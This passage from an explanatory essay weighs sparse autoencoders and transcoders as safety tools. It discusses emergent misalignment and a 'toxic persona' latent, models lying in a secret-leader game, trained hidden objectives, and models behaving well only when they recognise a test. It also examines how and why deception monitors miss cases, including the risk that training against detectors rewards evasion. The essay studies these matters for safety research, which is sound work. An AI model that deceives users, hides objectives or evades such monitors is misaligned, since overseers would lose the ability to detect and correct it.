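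In one example, Gemma-2-9B had to complete a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. Switching off the latent most strongly associated with the answer had almost no effect, but switching off the latent ranked 23rd raised the probability of "Turkish" from 0.349 to 0.403.

Choosing latents by association alone can also leave out useful ones. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that, across several methods and tasks, the latents with the highest statistical scores were not the best set for steering. Latents whose columns resembled the direction of a probe for the concept tended to steer about equally well. We would expect this if feature splitting had divided the concept among several latents.

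An analyst can use gradients to shortlist latents with little compute, but gradients only describe the effect of small changes. The effect of a large change also depends on how the gradient varies over the course of that change, so the analyst still has to run the intervention at the strength planned for deployment.

### Suggesting hypotheses

When an SAE suggests a hypothesis, the analyst can check it by other means, so the latent behind it does not have to be a true feature. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks. They looked at the data and found that only the harmless set contained questions. They fixed this and similar flaws before comparing detectors. These fixes probably helped the linear probe too.

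Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that seemed to fire on ungrammatical sentences but often didn't match the labels in a well-known grammar dataset. They had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority verdict differed from the dataset's label on 25% of them. In another dataset, a latent for punctuation led them to discover that AI-written texts were more likely than human ones to end in a full stop. They could have made both discoveries by looking at what an ordinary probe responded to, although existing websites that describe SAE latents made the search easier.

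These probes needed labels for a known task. *Position* recommends SAEs for discovering unknown concepts, and attributes the negative results to using SAEs to act on known ones. This fits the evidence on detection, where every test began with a concept that somebody had already labelled. Whether SAEs are better than other discovery methods is a separate question. Answering it requires giving each method the same amount of effort and counting the hypotheses that prove correct.

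Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used an SAE with 2.1 million latents to look for the cause in GPT-4o.

They ran 44 prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning and picked 1,000 latents whose average activity had increased. They then added each latent's column to the original model's activations and kept the ten that produced the most misaligned answers while leaving at most 10% of answers incoherent. Subtracting the same columns from the activations of fine-tuned models made those models less misaligned. The researchers interpreted one especially effective latent as a "toxic persona".

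Screening this many candidates will select some by luck. Suppose 10 of 1,000 latents matter, and a test detects 80% of those but also passes 5% of the rest. About 58 latents pass, but only 8 of them matter. If an equally good test is run on those 58 with fresh data, about 9 pass and 6 of them matter. Subtracting the columns in the fine-tuned models served as a second test of this kind, and luck is unlikely to explain latents that work in both directions. However, the procedure measured misalignment on the same 44 prompts it used to rank the latents, so new prompts would give a better estimate of the effect size.

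The steering results support the claim that these directions affect misalignment, but they don't show that the model represents a persona. Some evidence for that interpretation doesn't involve the SAE. When the researchers trained a reasoning model to give incorrect advice, its written reasoning sometimes included references to adopting another character, such as a "bad boy" persona or "AntiGPT". These references were much more common than in models trained to give correct advice.

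An audit's findings are harder to check when nobody knows what is wrong with the model. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden objective and other teams try to discover it, so the organisers can check the answers. Anthropic has run such a game. If a team using an SAE finds the objective, only a comparison with similar teams that have no SAE can show how much the SAE helped. Smith and colleagues gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority after their results on harmful requests, but remained optimistic about using SAEs to investigate unexplained behaviour.

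A hypothesis that came from an SAE can also be used to build a monitor, which needs its own test. Wang and colleagues report that the toxic persona latent separated misaligned from aligned models and sometimes became more active before their ordinary evaluation detected misalignment. They propose using such signals as an early warning. But they had ranked the latents by how much their activity rose in nine misaligned models, so the latent's success on those nine partly reflects how they chose it. A fairer test would fix the latent and its alarm threshold in advance, apply them to models trained in new ways, and count missed cases and false alarms.

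## Which safety claims need the features to be real?

Some safety arguments concern cases that nobody has labelled, so outcome tests cannot support them. A developer might argue that a model is not deceiving its users because no deception latent has fired, or that an audit was thorough because the dictionary covers everything the model represents. These arguments depend on how the latents relate to the model's own variables.

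| Claim | What it assumes | What can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Absence: no deception latent fired, so the model is not deceiving | A monitored latent fires whenever the model deceives | Absorption, or a concept with no latent |
| Completeness: the dictionary covers what the model represents | The reconstruction error contains nothing important | Rare, dense or nonlinear structure left in the error |
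| Identity: this latent is the model's concept of X | Latents match the model's variables one to one | Hedging, splitting, or several dictionaries that fit equally well |
| Mechanism: these latents are the steps of the computation | Latents affect one another as the model's variables do | A circuit that reaches the same output by another route |

### What silence is worth

Suppose that 1% of a model's conversations are deceptive, and that a deception latent fires in 2% of the honest ones. Let $m$ be its miss rate, the share of deceptive conversations in which it stays silent. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a conversation is deceptive when the latent is silent is

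$$\frac{0.01\,m}{0.01\,m + 0.99 \times 0.98}.$$

| Miss rate | Probability of deception after silence | Probability of deception after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2% | 29% |
| 80% | 0.8% | 9% |
| 98% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

A latent that misses 80% of deception cases is still useful when it fires, because deception is then about nine times as likely as before. When it doesn't fire, the probability of deception hardly changes. An analyst can therefore act when it fires without knowing the miss rate precisely, but needs to know that the miss rate is low before relying on it to rule out deception.

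An SAE can have a low training loss and still miss a concept most of the time. Suppose a concept appears in one activation in a million and, when it appears, contributes a tenth of the average variance. An SAE that ignores it leaves an extra ten-millionth of the variance unexplained, which is too little to notice. Absorption is even harder to detect from the loss, because a "dog" latent can miss every labrador without adding any reconstruction error.

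Even a limit on the reconstruction error of each activation would not show that the features are real, because many different sets of latents could produce the same reconstruction. Dorrell shows that such a limit holds for an L1 dictionary with ideal codes if extra latents cannot lower the loss. Every reconstruction then lies within $\lambda/2$ of its activation.

### How often do latents miss?

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, estimated how often latents fail to activate on texts similar to the ones that activate them. For each latent, they showed a language model 15 passages that activate it, had the model write ten similar ones, and counted how many of those activated the latent. In a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents, 1,347 of the latents they tested had an explanation score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 activated on at most half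 of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth.

The failures probably weren't caused by flaws in the new passages. In a blind comparison, people rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of those that did activate it. Wider SAEs, which have more latents, had lower sensitivity on average.

Most interpretable latents did well, but the test is biased in their favour. Tian and colleagues left out latents that fired too rarely or did not respond to shortened versions of their examples, which removed 79% of the sample at this width. The test also starts from texts on which the latent fires. If a "dog" latent never fires on labradors, its examples contain none, and the language model may not write about any. The miss rate for the whole concept could then be much higher than the measured rate.

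*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) examined deception latents while models were lying. In its experiment, 38 language models each played a secret leader in a party game, and other players asked the model which side it was on. Every model lied at least once. In Gemma Scope SAEs, latents with automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" did not activate during most of the lies, while one labelled as secrecy in interactions activated reliably. In Llama 3.3 70B, adjusting deception-related latents did not stop the lying, although adjusting a latent for bananas did stop the model from mentioning them.

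The results are preliminary, with 2 to 30 trials per model, and the problem may be the labels rather than the dictionary. A model may also represent bluffing in a game differently from deceiving a user. Whichever explanation is right, someone who had chosen latents by their labels would have missed most of these lies.

Other latents do respond to concealment. *43 SAE Features Differentiate Concealment from Confession* examines a model that Anthropic trained to be deceptive and released for research. After correcting for the number of tests, its author found 43 latents whose activity differed between responses that concealed something and responses that confessed. The difference reappeared in a separate release of the data but vanished when the author averaged over whole conversations instead of just the model's responses. A monitor can therefore miss deception because of how it combines tokens,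 even if latents that respond to it exist.

To support an absence claim, an analyst has to fix the detector's latents, threshold and method of combining tokens, then measure its miss rate on known deceptive cases. If the detector catches all of 100 independent cases, the miss rate for cases of that kind is below about 3% with 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 cases with no misses. Suitable cases are hard to find because researchers mostly have models that they made deceptive on purpose. Testing more of those models would not show how the detector performs on a model that became deceptive in some other way.

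### What the dictionary leaves out

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, hopes that looking inside models could let developers systematically block all jailbreaks and characterise a model's dangerous knowledge. A full list of that knowledge would require a complete dictionary, but current dictionaries are incomplete, and researchers call what they leave out "dark matter".

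Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error of SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They found the linear map $B$ that best predicts the error from the activation and split the error into two parts:

$$x - \hat{x} = \underbrace{Bx}_{\text{linear}} + \underbrace{r(x)}_{\text{nonlinear}}.$$

If an SAE merely lacks latents for some features, and the directions of those features barely overlap with the others, a linear map can recover them from the activation. The linear part may therefore contain features that a larger SAE would learn. Missing features of this kind would not explain the nonlinear part.

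The linear map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error, depending on the SAE. In layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 latents active, the total share of variance left unexplained by an SAE with $W$ latents roughly followed

$$0.186 + 2.708\,W^{-0.317}.$$

This curve gives 31% for 16,384 latents and 22% for a million, and it never falls below 18.6%. That floor is an extrapolation, but larger dictionaries clearly bring diminishing returns. The nonlinear part stayed at about 12% of the variance at every width tested. It shrank when more latents could fire, and at some other layers it also shrank somewhat as the dictionary grew.

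Two further experiments suggest that the nonlinear part of the error differs in kind from the linear part. SAEs trained on each part left 59% of the nonlinear part and 54% of the linear part unexplained, and the latents for the nonlinear part were slightly harder to interpret. An iterative search for better codes reduced the total error a little but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged, so a weak encoder is probably not its main cause. Curved concepts are one possible cause, although these experiments do not identify any.

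Engels and colleagues also tested whether the model uses what the SAE leaves out. They replaced activations with reconstructions, which made the model's predictions worse, and then added back one part of the error at a time. Each part improved the predictions roughly in proportion to its size, so the nonlinear part is not just harmless noise. But the experiment measured an average over tokens, so it cannot show whether either part contains a rare but dangerous concept.

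Training an SAE on narrower text reduces the linear part of its error. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that SAEs trained on clinical text had a smaller error on such text than Gemma Scope SAEs did, and that a larger share of the remaining error was nonlinear. The Gemma Scope SAEs, which were trained on general text, had missed linear structure that a dictionary could represent. An audit of medical or biological knowledge would be more complete with an SAE trained on that subject, but using the same SAE would probably make audits of other subjects less complete.

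### Running the model without the error

*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, an Alignment Forum post, asks how anyone could show that a model has no deception circuit, since an analyst who understands 99% of the model might have missed one in the remaining 1%. A commenter proposed running only the part that researchers understand. If the model used reconstructions in place of its activations, nothing could hide in the reconstruction error.

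The proposal works only if the reconstructed model is still useful. Researchers have tried a version of it with transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but use a few active latents to predict the output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block from its input. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced every MLP block of an 18-layer language model with a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents can also contribute to the outputs of later blocks. The resulting model had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was demanding because they had left out prompts on which the original was wrong or very confident.

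Newer replacements come closer to the original. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but it used different prompts, so this figure is not directly comparable with the earlier one. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaces all 32 MLP blocks of an image generator and gets pictures that are qualitatively the same but not identical.

These models still use the original attention layers, which move information between tokens in ways the transcoders do not explain. Another reply to the proposal raises a problem that would remain even with perfect agreement. A reconstruction can carry information in the exact strengths of its latents, or in latents whose labels are not quite accurate. For example, a "dog" latent that contains some of the "labrador" direction would pass that direction on, and an analyst who trusted the label would miss it. The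 labels can therefore still be wrong even though removing the error makes the dictionary complete for the new model.

### Is the latent the model's own concept?

Agreement between training runs is not enough to support an identity claim, because different runs can learn the same wrong direction. Labels are also weak evidence, as Ameisen and colleagues found when they studied addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

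Researchers ran a model on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers below 100 and recorded when each latent fired. The results corrected several labels they had based on examples from ordinary text. They had thought one latent fired whenever a sum ended in 5, but it fired only when a number ending in 6 was added to one ending in 9. Such mistakes are probably more common for concepts such as refusal than for arithmetic, because nobody can list all the cases of refusal.

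A concept may also have no single latent that represents it. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a latent that fired on all twelve. They found none, and latents tended to become more specific as transcoders grew. They therefore group related latents by hand, but this takes a lot of work and probably loses information.

An analyst can strengthen an identity claim by testing every case in a limited domain, as with addition, or by testing the exceptions that absorption would produce. For example, if a latent is the model's concept of "dog", switching it off should affect answers about labradors as well as other dogs.

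Disagreement between dictionaries gives a minimum for the error, even when the true direction is unknown. If two columns for the same concept are an angle $\theta$ apart, at least one of them must be $\theta/2$ or more from the true direction. Two columns with a cosine similarity of 0.7 are about 46° apart, so at least one is off by about 23° or more. In the example with different shares of labradors, the two "dog" columns were 23.5° apart, so at least one had to be off by 11.75° or more. The actual errors were 16.8° and 40.3°. Agreement between columns, however close, doesn't give a maximum for the error.

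### How circuit studies handle the error

Researchers use transcoders to trace how a model reaches an answer. For a given prompt, Ameisen and colleagues draw an attribution graph, whose nodes include the input tokens, the active latents and the possible outputs. Each arrow shows how much one node directly contributes to another. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes such graphs as "(partially)" revealing the steps a model took.

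The transcoders' errors would change later activations and could change the answer, so the researchers add them back. Let $f(x)$ be the output of an MLP block and $g(x)$ the transcoder's prediction. For a prompt with input $x_0$, they use

$$g(x) + \big[f(x_0) - g(x_0)\big],$$

where the term in brackets is a constant. At $x = x_0$ this equals $f(x_0)$ exactly. As *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains, the corrected model behaves identically to the original, but only on that input.

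The match provides no evidence about the mechanism, because it would be exact for any transcoder, even one that always outputs zero. In the earlier example of a line fitted to a curve, the model computes $x^2$ and the transcoder has learned $x - 1/6$. At $x = 1$, adding a correction of $1/6$ makes the transcoder's output equal the model's output of 1. If we raise $x$ to 1.1 with that correction held fixed, the model's output rises by 0.21, but the corrected line rises by only 0.1.

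In an attribution graph, the corrections appear as error nodes, which affect other nodes but have no inputs. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much these errors matter. The completeness score is the share of nodes' inputs that doesn't come from error nodes, weighted by each node's importance. The replacement score is stricter, because it counts only influence that can be traced back to the input tokens. In one representative graph, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. Separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.78 for completeness but only 0.37 for replacement, because errors at many steps break the longer paths.

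Error nodes can hide what a safety analyst wants to see. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a scrambled request to write malware, and the model refused. They could not trace where the refusal came from because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The transcoder's errors were probably larger because the scrambled text, like many jailbreaks, was unlike typical training text.

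### Do the latents interact like the model's variables?

A mechanism claim predicts what happens when an analyst changes a latent, so interventions provide better evidence than the corrected output. Ameisen and colleagues switched off latents, compared the effects on other latents with the influence shown in the graph, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. They also made the same change in the original model and in the corrected replacement. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew substantially over further layers.

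These results support using the graphs to suggest hypotheses, but not reading them as a full account of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues say most of their tests of particular circuits were coarse, since they usually changed groups of latents together and used whichever layer gave the strongest effect. They also warn that a transcoder with no error on its training data could still have learned a different function from the model's and could fail on unfamiliar inputs.

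The graphs also omit some steps by design. The researchers hold fixed where the model attends, so a graph can show that information moved between tokens but not why. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that Haiku copied the letter "B", but not how it had picked that answer. The graphs leave out inactive latents by default, though an explanation can depend on them. For example, a model might answer a question because something suppressed its "can't answer" latents.

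Lim, Leow and Chia (2026) show in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* how hard it is to support a claim about deception with a graph. They told Qwen3-4B a secret word, instructed it to keep the word hidden, and then asked for it. They counted the model as deceptive if it did not reveal the word. By this definition, a model can be deceptive just by following an instruction, without trying to make anyone believe something false.

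From the graphs, they picked 112 latents related to secrecy or concealment and tested the ten most common. Suppressing those ten made the model reveal the word in every case where it had withheld it. Strengthening them made the model withhold the word in 21% of the cases where it had revealed it, but also reveal it in 50% of the cases where it had withheld it. If the latents were simply steps towards concealment, strengthening them should not have made the model reveal the word.

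The interventions were also extreme. According to the formula in the paper, suppression subtracted five times a latent's activation, leaving it at minus four times its normal value, although latents are never negative on their own. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one steering strength, one model and one set of transcoders. Their results show that the latents affect whether the model reveals the word, but are weak evidence that the graph gives the actual steps.

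A circuit can also reproduce a model's usual answers but not its mistakes, which are often what safety analysts want to explain. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) reports this problem in circuits made of the model's own components, where a faulty dictionary cannot be the cause. On a task that required completing a sentence with the right name, one circuit matched 98.7% of the model's correct answers but reproduced only 9.3% of its errors exactly. Searching for the circuit with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers raised the match on errors to 44.2% but lowered the match on correct answers to 91.4%. An explanation of a dangerous behaviour therefore needs testing on examples of that behaviour, not just on the model's average output.

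### Can several imperfect methods make up for one another?

Defenders of interpretability can accept all this and still argue that partial coverage is worth having, because even a weak detector has some chance of catching a deceptive model. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* expresses doubt that any current method can be highly reliable, but recommends using interpretability alongside other methods as a source of "de-correlated signal".

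The chance of catching a deceptive model can grow with each deceptive conversation. If a detector catches 20% of deceptive conversations and a model deceives in ten of them, the chance of at least one correct alarm is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89%, assuming detections are independent across conversations. If the detector fails because the latent never fires for this kind of deception, more conversations don't help. The detector would also raise about 20 false alarms in every 1,000 honest conversations, so someone has to investigate the alarms by other means.

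The same condition applies to combining methods. Suppose two detectors have miss rates $m_1$ and $m_2$, and let $m_{12}$ be the share of cases that both miss. Whatever the relation between them,

$$\max(0,\; m_1 + m_2 - 1) \;\le\; m_{12} \;\le\; \min(m_1, m_2).$$

If two detectors each miss 60% of cases, together they miss between 20% and 60%. If their misses are independent, they miss 36%. But some deception may be harder for every method to detect. Suppose both detectors always miss the same half of the cases, and each independently misses 20% of the other half. Each still misses 60% overall, but together they miss 52%, so adding the second detector lowers the miss rate by only 8 percentage points.

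Different SAEs are likely to miss many of the same things. Engels and colleagues found that larger SAEs had large errors on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones, and absorption lowers the loss in every training run. Combining SAEs with methods that fail for other reasons is more promising than combining several SAEs. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), from FAR.AI, argues that developers cannot trust evaluations of a model's behaviour unless they can reliably detect deception. A model might behave well only because it recognises a test, and a detector that reads activations could then catch deception that doesn't show in its behaviour. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post adds that companies train a model's outputs heavily to look friendly, so its activations may be more reliable evidence than its words.

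This is a good reason to expect the detectors to be somewhat independent, but it doesn't measure how independent they are. They may also stop being independent if developers train a model against both, because that training rewards any behaviour that both miss.

An analyst who does not know how the two detectors' misses are related can use the upper bound. Suppose tests show miss rates of at most 30% and 40%, and each detector raises false alarms in at most 2% of honest conversations. Together they miss at most 30% of deceptive conversations and raise false alarms in at most 4% of honest ones. With the 1% prior, if neither detector raises an alarm, the probability of deception is at most 0.32%. If the misses were independent, the limit would be about 0.13%. To justify a figure below 0.32%, the analyst would have to run both detectors on the same deceptive conversations and count how many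 both miss.
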